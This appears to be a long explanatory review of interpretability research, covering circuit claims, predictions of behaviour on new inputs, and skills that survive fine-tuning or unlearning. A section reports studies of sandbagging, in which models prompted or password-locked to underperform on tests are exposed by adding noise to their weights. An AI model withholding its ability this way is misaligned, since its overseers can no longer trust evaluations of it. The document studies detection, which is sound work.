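Suppose this unit, m, is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". Another quantity, n, controls the verb, which is plural if n is positive. For both subjects, n is −1. We can also describe the same state with the coordinates p = m + n and q = m − n, which amount to a rotation and a change of scale. "The man" has p = −3 and q = −1, while "the woman" has p = 1 and q = 3. Taking p from "the woman" and keeping q from "the man" gives m = 0 and n = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The reverse swap gives n = −3, and the verb stays singular.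 Gender appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural, although the model never uses the gender unit.

A parasite feature, as Sutter and colleagues call it, connects a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They proved that a linear map can make this connection whenever the inputs are well enough separated along the first direction, and a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

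They then found such features in real models. In Pythia-1B, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. That feature was chosen to be absurd, but a second case is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might use a variable that records whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry variable with the second's should change the first answer to 81. Searches using rotations had not found this variable, but the more flexible map produced the predicted changes.

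If the model relied on the directions the map had found, removing them should damage its arithmetic, but accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This is strong evidence against the carry interpretation, though not conclusive, because other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a missing one. Sutter and colleagues also found that they could make the same signal change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no carrying procedure would do.

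Checking where ordinary inputs lie in activation space can also expose a false match with an algorithm. If the model uses a feature, such as the number of the subject, inputs with singular subjects already lie where the model produces singular verbs, and likewise for plurals. In the parasitic cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. High interchange accuracy is therefore necessary for a match, but not sufficient.

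### How many experiments a claim needs

Once the candidate explanations and the permitted interventions are fixed, it is possible to calculate how much evidence a claim requires, as He and colleagues do in a November 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

They start with the recurrent network and the feed-forward chain that produce each output with the same probability but differ in integrated information. Each of the recurrent network's four units turns on, with some errors, if an odd number of the other three were on one step earlier. The input is the state of unit 1, and the output is its state two steps later. After one step, units 2, 3 and 4 have each combined unit 1's starting state with those of two other units. When unit 1 combines their results, every starting state except its own has been counted twice and cancels out, so it recovers the input. The chain copies the input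 from unit 1 to unit 2 and then to unit 3. With the error rates that He and colleagues chose, the output matches the input 57.8 per cent of the time in both systems.

Recording unit 2 after the first step distinguishes the two systems. In the chain, unit 2 usually matches the input. In the recurrent network, it also depends on units 3 and 4, and it usually has the opposite value to the input if those two units start in different states. With a sensor that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, about 17 trials are enough for odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

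But recording is not always enough. In a similar network with two units that nobody can record, the recordings depend only on the product of those units' fidelities (reliability, from 0 for a random unit to 1 for a perfect one). Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 would produce the same data as 0.64 and 0.5, however long the recording. Setting one unrecorded unit to a chosen value just once makes the two cases distinguishable.

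He and colleagues summarise such differences in a number, D\*. It is the average information per trial, under the best choice of experiments, that separates the real mechanism from the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false. If D\* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, a procedure that asserts false claims with probability at most α, and is sure to assert this true one eventually, needs on average at least

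log(1/α) / D\*

trials, where log is the natural logarithm. For α = 0.05 the numerator is 3.00, so D\* = 0.01 requires about 300 trials.

Suppose the claim is that swapping a particular set of attention heads transfers the donor's answer more than 90 per cent of the time. If the true rate is 94 per cent, D\* is about 0.01 and the minimum is about 300 interventions. The minimum rises to about 1,260 at 92 per cent and about 5,200 at 91 per cent, because D\* shrinks roughly with the square of the distance between the true rate and the threshold. In tests on language models and a recurrent network, the number of interventions actually needed was between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum, so the 94 per cent case could take from about 1,000 to 5,700.

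Researchers usually measure many candidate circuits on one batch of prompts and report those that exceed the threshold, but some will exceed it by luck. When He and colleagues tested this practice on claims that were false by half a percentage point, it accepted them 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000. Their procedure, which accounts for the number of candidates, accepted none in 3,600 attempts.

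### Circuits of different sizes

He and colleagues applied the theory to circuit size. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether the number of ones so far in a binary sequence is odd. In each test, a network reads three digits from a base sequence and, separately, three from a donor sequence. They then replace some units' activations from the base sequence with those from the donor, and the network reads three more digits. They define circuit size as the smallest number of components whose activations, when swapped together, make the network give the donor's answer more often than a chosen threshold.

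For example, the base might begin 110 and the donor 100, with both continuing 010. The base then has three ones and the donor two, so a successful swap changes the answer from odd to even. There are only 512 such combinations, so He and colleagues could calculate every success rate exactly. All 30 networks were 100 per cent accurate, but at a 90 per cent threshold the circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

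They also compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that another group had trained from different random seeds. The task was again to complete a sentence with the right name, and all six models were between 98.9 and 99.8 per cent accurate. At the 90 per cent threshold, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads and the other models needed two each. In each of the five, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was sufficient. GPT-2 small was also trained differently, so its larger circuit cannot be attributed to the seed alone. But at the 95 per cent threshold, the other five models, which differed only in seed, needed two or three heads.

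A difference in circuit size can reflect only a slight difference in success rate. In one of the five models, the circuit size at the 95 per cent threshold went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed. The success rate of the best pair of heads had drifted just below the threshold and then back above it. Comparing the success rates themselves is therefore more informative than comparing circuit sizes.

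Networks with the same circuit size can also use different algorithms. In both A and B, swapping the two hidden units together between binary inputs with different answers always transfers the donor's answer, while swapping only one does so at most half the time. Both networks therefore have a circuit size of two at a threshold of 90 per cent, although one adds its inputs and the other subtracts them.

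Networks that do the same calculation can also have circuits of different sizes. If we replace h1 in A with two identical units, each with half the outgoing weight, the network still calculates the same sum and the same excess, but now three units have to be swapped. Circuit size measures how many components share control over the answer at the place where the researcher intervenes. It does not show what those components calculate, or what happened before the information reached them. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, makes the more general point that it is unclear what would count as finding the "same circuit" in two models.

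For larger models, where nobody can calculate every success rate, He and colleagues registered their claims in advance. They used seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights and three tasks: completing names, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. They searched for small sets of attention heads and ran a pilot study to estimate how often swapping them would work. They then recorded each claim, in the form "at most k heads are enough", along with a prediction of how many interventions it would take to establish.

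He and colleagues established 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range in 89 per cent of cases, although they had set the range to contain it in only 80 per cent. Every set of heads also exceeded its threshold on new prompts. The success rate was high partly because they registered only claims that the pilot had supported, and tested only those they expected to need a manageable number of interventions. The results are good evidence that the procedure can confirm a promising claim with a predictable number of interventions, but they provide little evidence of how often published claims about circuits are true.

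Showing that no smaller circuit is enough takes far more interventions, because every smaller set of heads has to be ruled out. Testing all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and testing all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of claim together determined the exact circuit size. Among three models from the Qwen2.5 family that recalled capitals with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy, the one with 1.5 billion weights needed exactly two heads, while the smaller and larger ones each needed three. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the third head may only be sharing work that two heads do in the 1.5-billion-weight model.

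## Can a model's internals predict what it does on new inputs?

Knowing a model's mechanism is most useful if it helps predict what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried. Researchers can test this by examining a model's internals on familiar inputs only, predicting its answers on new ones, and checking the predictions. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* for hundreds of small transformers whose training data fitted two different rules.

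### Two rules for parentheses

The task is to decide whether a string of parentheses is valid. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening parentheses as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. You can apply either rule by hand by tracking the depth, which starts at 0, goes up by 1 at each opening parenthesis and goes down by 1 at each closing one. Both rules require a final depth of 0, and the nesting rule also requires that the depth never falls below 0.

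| String | Depth after each symbol | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | valid | valid |
| `()((` | 1, 0, 1, 2 | invalid | invalid |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | valid | invalid |

The training data deliberately left the rule underspecified. Half the strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a model could label all of them correctly with either rule. The new inputs were 1,000 strings like `())(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. A model that counts accepts all of them and a model that checks nesting rejects all of them, so the share a model rejects shows which rule it is closer to.

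Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers, varying the number of attention heads, the weight decay and the random seeds. Every model correctly classified at least 99 per cent of held-out familiar strings. On the new strings, the models fell into clusters, including one that accepted nearly everything, as the counting rule does, and another that rejected most strings, as the nesting rule does. Few models followed the nesting rule strictly, with 28 rejecting at least 90 per cent of the new strings and three rejecting them all.

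On new strings, the 18 models in a third cluster accepted those that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected all others, a rule that nobody had built into the data. This rule would be right on only about three quarters of familiar strings, so the models must have used something else there. All 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. If so, a mechanism with no detectable effect on familiar inputs can determine a model's answers on new ones.

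### Attention patterns that predicted the rule

The models gave their answer at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues measured each head's attention from that marker to each symbol. They called a position a violation if the depth there was below 0. In the familiar string `()))`, the depths are 1, 0, −1 and −2, so the last two positions are violations. A head tracks violations in this string if it gives each of them more attention than either of the other positions, or gives each of them less. They classed a head as hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that had both violations and other positions.

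A model that only counts can reject `()))` without detecting where the depth went negative. Li and colleagues therefore expected models with hierarchical heads to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings. However, only 68 per cent of the models that rejected more than half had such a head, so its absence is a less reliable predictor of how a model treats the new strings.

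They also tested predictions on models held out from the analysis. The table gives each predictor's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing would give 0.5. The attention statistics are general ones, such as the largest weight, and do not use violations.

| Predictor | Training settings seen before | New training settings |
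|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the held-out models shared their depth and weight decay with models already tested, those settings predicted behaviour better than the internals did. Internals helped when the combination of settings was new. The general statistics did slightly better than the hierarchical heads, so the prediction does not depend on interpreting the heads correctly. But learning which statistics indicate nesting requires models whose behaviour on the new strings is already known, whereas the idea behind the hierarchical heads suggests a prediction without such examples.

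A second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. They were larger, with six layers and about 19 million weights, and differed essentially only in their seeds. In the familiar sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

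Here the predictor was an attention head in the first three layers. Just before the question began, this head gave more than a fifth of its attention to the main auxiliary on at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine of the 79 models had such a head, and 76 per cent of those favoured the main-clause rule on new sentences (AUROC 0.76). This is weaker evidence than the parentheses result. The reported figures imply that about two thirds of all 79 models favoured that rule, so predicting it every time would have been right nearly as often as relying on the head. The main auxiliary was also always the first auxiliary in the familiar sentences, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would show the same pattern. The head's presence does correlate with the main-clause rule, but the attention pattern alone does not suggest which rule to expect.

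### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

Most hierarchical heads in the parentheses models were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always paid more attention to violations. Sign-matching heads paid more attention to violations only if the last position was one, and otherwise preferred positions without violations. Every new string ends at depth 0, which is not a violation, so on `())(` a sign-matching head would attend to every position except the third.

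To test whether the models relied on these patterns, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. This made the nesting rule less accurate on the new strings in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads help implement the rule. It made the rule more accurate in models with sign-matching heads, so those heads interfered with the rule even though they were more common in models that followed it. Doing this to one head at a time had the same but weaker effects.

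This result applies only to heads that Li and colleagues had classified by their attention on the new strings. When they classified heads on familiar strings, as the prediction requires, flattening attention tended to reduce nesting accuracy for both types. A head's type can change between the two sets. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the new ones. The experiment therefore shows that an attention pattern can be associated with a rule and still work against it, but it doesn't show that the heads used for the prediction usually work against the rule.

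The same intervention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average. Its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24), but accuracy on familiar strings barely changed in most models, so there was little variation to correlate. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup circuits that compensate for the lost attention on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. If ablating a component has no effect on familiar inputs, that is therefore weak evidence that the component will not matter on other inputs.

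Flattening the predictive heads in the question-forming models changed their behaviour on new sentences by less than a percentage point on average, and the models still answered every familiar sentence correctly.

### Is a correlation enough?

Li and colleagues defend their approach with instrumentalism, the view that scientific theories are tools for predicting observations and need not describe reality. On this view, a hierarchical pattern only needs to predict a model's answers, whether or not it produces them. Li and colleagues compare their method to genetic studies, which can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without first tracing the mechanism.

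In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably signal what it will do. They tested one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to predict which of its answers would be wrong after a change that should not affect the task, such as translating a prompt or adding spelling mistakes.

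Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an algorithm that earlier researchers had proposed for the task. It then uses interchange interventions to find where the model represents one of the algorithm's variables.

1. Run the model on the new input and record the activations that carry the variable.
2. Insert them into runs on several familiar inputs that the model answers correctly.
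3. Measure how reliably the outputs change as the algorithm predicts.

For example, when the task is to complete a sentence with a name, the variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name mentioned. Suppose the new sentence is in another language and its answer is the first name. Inserting the variable's value from that sentence into the model as it processes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" should change the answer from "Mary" to "John". If the insertion has the expected effect on many familiar sentences, the model has probably represented the variable clearly, and its answer to the new sentence is more likely to be right.

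Huang and colleagues compared this with two common alternatives. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own output as a measure of confidence. The other is a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the last token of the prompt. The table gives each method's AUROC, here the probability of ranking a right answer above a wrong one, on one altered version of each of the five tasks. If a method had several versions, the table shows the best one.

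| Task and change | Output probability | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a price is in a range, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Completing a name, different language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions (MMLU), distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
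| Following instructions (UnlearnHP), longer prompts | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten tests with altered inputs, and improved on earlier methods by 13.84 per cent on average. Its advantage was smaller on unaltered inputs. In the name task, for example, output probability already scored 0.935.

These results do not show how much of the improvement comes from using causal features, because simulation also works differently from a probe and requires many more runs of the model. A fairer comparison is between probes of the same kind, some trained on activations that carry the algorithm's variables and others on activations that do not. The probes trained on causal activations scored clearly higher on seven of the ten altered tests, and the scores were within 0.01 of each other on two. On the remaining test, which used reworded sentences for the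 name task, the probe trained on non-causal activations scored higher (0.749 against 0.665). This supports the claim that causal features tend to be more robust, though not always.

A causal role was not enough for a good prediction either, since some activations in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted poorly whether it was right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these activations easily even when it goes on to answer incorrectly. The approach also needs a plausible algorithm to start from. For exam questions on subjects from law to algebra, the researchers could base the algorithm only on the shared multiple-choice format, and simulation did only slightly better than output probability.

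The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because one predicts which rule each of many models follows and the other predicts which of a single model's answers are wrong. Flattening the predictive heads in the question-forming models had almost no effect, which is still a problem for the causal view. But those heads were only moderately predictive, and other heads may have compensated for them.

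A correlation is not enough to show that two models share a mechanism. A model with violation-detecting heads and a model with sign-matching heads may both follow the nesting rule, but the same intervention can push their behaviour in opposite directions. A correlation found in one group of models may also weaken in another, as when AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 under new training settings.

Causal findings can also fail to generalise to new inputs. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a feature for refusing requests that researchers identified on chat-formatted text, but which did not generalise to web text. They also imagine a translation model whose training data includes male doctors but no female doctors and no other men. A neuron that causes the model to choose the masculine article could represent "doctor" or "male", and experiments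 on inputs like the training data could not distinguish the two. Lee and colleagues want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, which would require testing both interpretations of the neuron on sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs.

### Comparing a model's circuits across image styles

If a model uses the same circuit to recognise dogs in photographs and in paintings, it may also recognise them in sketches. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, turn this idea into a score for a single model. They extract a circuit for each class of object in each style of image, and measure how similar the circuits are as graphs of units and connections. The score is

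average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes,

where each comparison is between two styles. Suppose the circuits for dogs in photographs and paintings have a similarity of 0.8, and those for horses 0.7. If the similarities between a dog circuit in one style and a horse circuit in the other are 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A low score can mean that the circuit for a class changes with the style, or that circuits for different classes are hard to tell apart.

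Banerjee and colleagues calculated the score for 48 image classifiers with different architectures and training methods, using only the styles in the classifiers' training data. They ranked the classifiers by score and by accuracy on a style left out of training. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.82 and 0.79 on two larger collections. A simpler predictor, accuracy on held-out images in the familiar styles, had a correlation of 0.73 on PACS. So the circuits seem to contain information about performance on new styles that accuracy on familiar styles does not.

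The comparison with measures of representational similarity is less convincing. The correlation was 0.58 for CKA and 0.14 for representational similarity analysis, but Banerjee and colleagues applied these measures to numerical summaries of the circuits. Researchers normally apply them to the layers' activations, so the low correlations are weak evidence about how well ordinary comparisons of activations would predict accuracy.

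Banerjee and colleagues argue that a model with perfect accuracy in every style must keep its circuits for each class similar across styles and distinct from those for other classes. For imperfect models, they assume that more accurate ones have higher scores, and their only evidence is these experiments. They describe the method as working from the weights alone, but extracting the circuits involves further training on images in the familiar styles. The method also applies only to classifiers. A rival circuit method that could use unlabelled images in the new style had a correlation of 0.98 among vision transformers on PACS, compared with 0.91 for theirs.

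### Straight lines between models

A model's weights can also give some indication of how it will generalise. Juneja and colleagues found that fine-tuned BERT models that used syntax and those that relied on something closer to a list of words lie in separate regions of low error in weight space. One could therefore try to predict which strategy a model uses by checking whether the error stays low along the straight line between its weights and those of a model whose strategy is known.

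Simple examples show that this test can be wrong in both directions. Every point on the line between the linear models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) fits their training data, yet one model uses only the intended feature and the other only the shortcut. The error is high halfway between the two networks for max(a, b), although they compute the same function. A low-error line is therefore a clue about strategy, but its reliability has to be checked for each kind of model, as with the attention patterns in the parentheses models.

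### Explanations that match only on familiar inputs

To explain a network, researchers often replace part of it with something simpler and check that the outputs stay the same. The simplified model may match the original's outputs only on the inputs they checked. For example, Network A computes exclusive-or as h1 − 2·h2. On the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), h2 is zero, so dropping it doesn't change the output. But on (1, 1), the simplified network, y = h1, outputs 2 instead of 0.

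Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023) found the same problem in trained transformers. They trained two-layer models to predict the next symbol in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. An attention head in the second layer finds it by matching queries with keys, each a list of 32 numbers.

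Friedman and colleagues simplified these lists by keeping only the few directions in which they varied most on training strings. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings with familiar bracket patterns. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. At nesting depths 11 and 12, which were deeper than any in training, a version with eight directions failed in many cases that the original handled correctly. Anyone who relied on the simplified models would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

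The directions that vary most seem to capture coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even. That is often enough to find the right bracket in familiar strings, but new strings can require the exact depth. Fitting the simplification to a wider range of strings might help in some cases, but the method would still discard a feature that accounts for little of the variation, even if that feature matters on new inputs.

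Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues made the head give all its attention to the highest-scoring position instead of spreading it. This changed little on familiar strings or on new patterns of familiar depth, but on deeper strings the simplified model was slightly more accurate than the original, so it understated the original's errors. A simplification can therefore match the original on one kind of new input but not on another.

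The problem also appeared in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java programs. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time and measured how many of the original model's correct predictions stayed the same. Agreement was consistently lower for programs in JavaScript, PHP and Go than for new Java programs, though it was no lower for more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest for tasks that need a precise rule, such as closing brackets or repeating a name used earlier. For repeated names, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. These models were small, and Friedman and colleagues note that simplifying a whole circuit could make the mismatch worse.

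## Do models with the same outputs respond alike to further training or damage?

When two models give the same outputs on a set of inputs, testing them on new inputs can reveal a difference between them. Another test is to keep the inputs and change both models' weights in the same way, either by training them a little further or by adding random noise. Models with identical weights react identically to the same change, so if the two react differently, their weights must already have differed in some way that the original outputs did not reveal.

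For example, suppose someone sets both output weights of network A to zero. A second network has the hidden units ReLU(a) and ReLU(b), and its output weights are also zero. Both networks now output 0 for every input. Network A can relearn exclusive-or just by restoring its output weights to 1 and −2. The second network has to change its hidden layer as well, because any weighted sum of a and b that gives 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0) gives 2 for (1, 1) instead of 0.

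A different reaction does not show which internal difference caused it. The two networks below both compute y = v·ReLU(u·x), and they differ only by a rescaling that leaves the output unchanged. The table shows the effect of one step of gradient descent towards an output of 2 at x = 1, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01. Separately, it shows the effect of adding 0.1 to both original weights.

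| u | v | Output at x = 1 | After one training step | After the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.02 |

After one step, the second network has learned the new target and the first has barely started, even though both do the same calculation. A difference in learning speed is therefore evidence of different mechanisms only if the experiment makes other explanations, like the one in this example, unlikely.

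### Skills that fine-tuning hides

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), an early account of hidden skills, Jain and colleagues argued that fine-tuning can conceal a skill without removing it. One of their models scored 99.9 per cent on its original task. After the longer of two periods of fine-tuning on another task, it scored 100 per cent on that task and 9.1 per cent on the original. This fall in accuracy cannot show whether the model has lost the old computation, because zeroing network A's output weights has a similar effect.

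The question became practical with unlearning, the attempt to remove a particular skill or piece of knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which a little fine-tuning quickly restored what a model had supposedly unlearned. The unlearning methods may have been too crude, leaving traces in the outputs that a better method would remove. Lee and colleagues tested this possibility by training a model to imitate an ideal target.

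### Imitating a model that never learned the skill

The experiment compares models that behave alike but have different histories:

1. Train a base model on data for both a wanted and an unwanted skill.
2. Train a second model, the oracle, on data for the wanted skill only.
3. Distil the oracle into two students, training them to match its output probabilities on both kinds of data. One student starts from the base model's weights and the other from random weights.
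4. Fine-tune the oracle and both students on the unwanted skill, and compare how fast they learn it.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted skill | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Unwanted skill | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Size of every model | 100 million weights | 300 million weights |
| Data for relearning | About 8 million tokens | About 2 million tokens |

Both students ended with a KL divergence from the oracle close to zero. But the student that started from the base model relearned the unwanted skill quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. The fast student's outputs resembled those of a model that had never seen Korean, or never seen multiplication, but its weights still contained something that made the skill easy to recover.

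The design rules out some simpler explanations. The models in each comparison have the same size and layout, and the students had the same teacher. A single learning rate might have suited one student better than the other, so Lee and colleagues tried ten rates, from one millionth to one thousandth, and took the best result for each model at each check. The oracle serves as a baseline because a model can learn a skill quickly without having had it before. In an online discussion of the paper, *distillation robustifies unlearning*, one of the researchers notes that even the oracle reached 50 per cent on the unwanted arithmetic. Only progress beyond the oracle's therefore suggests a hidden skill.

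The divergence was close to zero but not zero, so small differences in the outputs could still reflect the skill. The fast student had also been through an extra round of training, which may have changed the scale of its weights or made them easier to train. Testing a student that started from a model of English and a third language would help separate leftover Korean from these general effects. Leftover Korean is still the most likely explanation, given how closely the slow student tracked the oracle, but the learning curves do not show whether it is word meanings, grammar or something else.

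### Copying outputs into fresh or damaged weights

Developers who want to remove a skill rarely have an oracle to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore used existing unlearning methods to suppress the skill, then distilled the resulting model into a randomly initialised network. One of these methods, MaxEnt, trains a model to assign equal probability to every token when it processes unwanted text.

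| Measure | Before MaxEnt | After MaxEnt |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on English | 4.94 | 4.99 |
| Loss on Korean | 3.47 | 12.38 |
| Accuracy on addition and subtraction | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Accuracy on multiplication and division | 86.8% | 1.3% |

The loss on Korean is nearly 12.45, which is what a model would get by giving each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, so the outputs show no knowledge of Korean. The model still relearned Korean quickly, whereas students distilled from it into random weights were much slower. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account by one of the paper's authors, suggests that suppression disconnects the machinery for Korean but leaves it in place, so fine-tuning only has to reconnect it. On this account, a student with random initial weights never builds that machinery because it can imitate the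 outputs without it.

Unlearning has to come before distillation, because a teacher's outputs can reveal a skill even on harmless data. Suppose a teacher can name the two cities where a company has data centres, and its developers want to keep the first location secret. They remove every sentence that mentions the first data centre from the student's training data. But when the teacher processes a harmless sentence about the second, it gives both cities a high probability, so the student learns both locations. In the same discussion, the researchers describe a preliminary experiment with short stories in which a student picked up the unwanted skill this way. This did not happen with English and Korean, which share less context.

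Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights instead of replacing them. Their method, UNDO, changes each weight matrix to

(1 − α)·old weights + α·β·random weights,

and then distils the undamaged model into the damaged copy. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, the old weights shrink to 40 per cent of their size. Greater damage made relearning slower but required more distillation to restore the wanted skills. For Korean, an α of 0.2 already made a noticeable difference, while arithmetic needed about 0.55. Resistance to relearning therefore comes in degrees, without a clear line between a hidden skill and a missing one.

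UNDO's damage also partly rescales the weights. When Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a public language model, they set β to zero, so the method only multiplied every weight by 0.75 and added no noise. The model then relearned hazardous knowledge more slowly, but shrinking the weights can by itself change how fast a network learns, as the rescaled networks show. The model also lost some of its wanted skills: after distillation, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 55 to 49 per cent, and with α = 0.6 it fell to 25 per cent, no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the model's original training.

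### Adding noise to detect withheld ability

A model may do badly on a test because it cannot do the task or because it withholds its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Adding noise to the weights might distinguish the two cases. Noise usually lowers the score of a model that is already performing as well as it can, but it can raise a sandbagging model's score by disrupting whatever keeps it from giving the right answer.

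*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports tests of this idea on models prompted to underperform. With five random sets of noise, at strengths from 0 to 0.01, scores rose consistently, but single sets were less reliable. A single set counted as a success if it raised the score by more than noise ever did when the model was not sandbagging. The success rate ranged from 61 per cent for Llama-8b to 100 per cent for a fine-tuned Mistral-7b, so a single set could miss sandbagging in Llama-8b 39 per cent of the time.

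Adding noise to the weights also improved the scores of password-locked models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, but never when the password was present. The weights are the same in both cases, so their scale cannot explain the difference. This makes the comparison cleaner than one between separately trained models, which can differ in their sensitivity to noise even if they compute the same function, as Braun and colleagues showed for linear networks. But the models that were not sandbagging could do the task, so the comparison is weaker evidence about models that cannot.

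The size of an improvement is hard to interpret. The study found no consistent scaling factor across models and tests, and password-locked models could recover at a different rate from prompted ones. A higher score also may not reflect restored ability. On questions with four options, a model that avoids the right answers scores below 25 per cent, so noise that made its answers random would raise its score to about 25 per cent.

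### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also transfer traits that the data do not seem to contain. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes their set-up. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a student on these sequences and ask it about animals. The student sometimes prefers cats too, most consistently when it and the teacher come from the same model.

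A tiny network shows why the starting weights might matter. It has one hidden unit, u·x, which feeds an answer, p·u·x, and an unrelated output, q·u·x. In this example, training changes only u, which starts at 1. The teacher learns to give a larger answer, which raises u to 1.5 and also changes its unrelated output. Two students then learn to match only the teacher's unrelated output.

| | p | q | u after training | Unrelated output at x = 1 | Answer at x = 1 |
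|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Student with the teacher's p and q | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Student with a different p | −2 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | −3 |

Both students match the teacher perfectly on the output they were trained on. The first also learns the teacher's answer, while the second moves further from it, from −2 to −3.

The general argument uses gradients. Let d be a small change that training makes to the teacher's weights, and let the matrix J give the effect of each weight on each output for the unrelated data. The outputs of a student that still has the teacher's starting weights differ from the teacher's by about J·d. If the student is trained to minimise the squared difference, its first step is proportional to Jᵀ·J·d. The dot product of this step with d is proportional to ‖J·d‖², which is never negative, so the step never opposes the teacher's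 change. If d was a gradient step towards the trait, the student's small step cannot weaken the trait and usually strengthens it. This guarantee does not extend to a student with different starting weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for image classifiers and adds that the number of unrelated outputs limits how many independent directions of change the student can learn from them.

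The guarantee covers one small step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect lasts. They trained a teacher network to classify handwritten digits with ten of its outputs, and left its other three outputs out of the training. They then trained a student with the teacher's starting weights to match only those three outputs, on images of random noise. Averaged over 100 seeds, the student classified 55.28 per cent of real digits correctly, although it had never been trained on any. The gradients for matching and for classifying digits were nearly at right angles, but in 78 per cent of steps the angle between them was slightly under 90 degrees.

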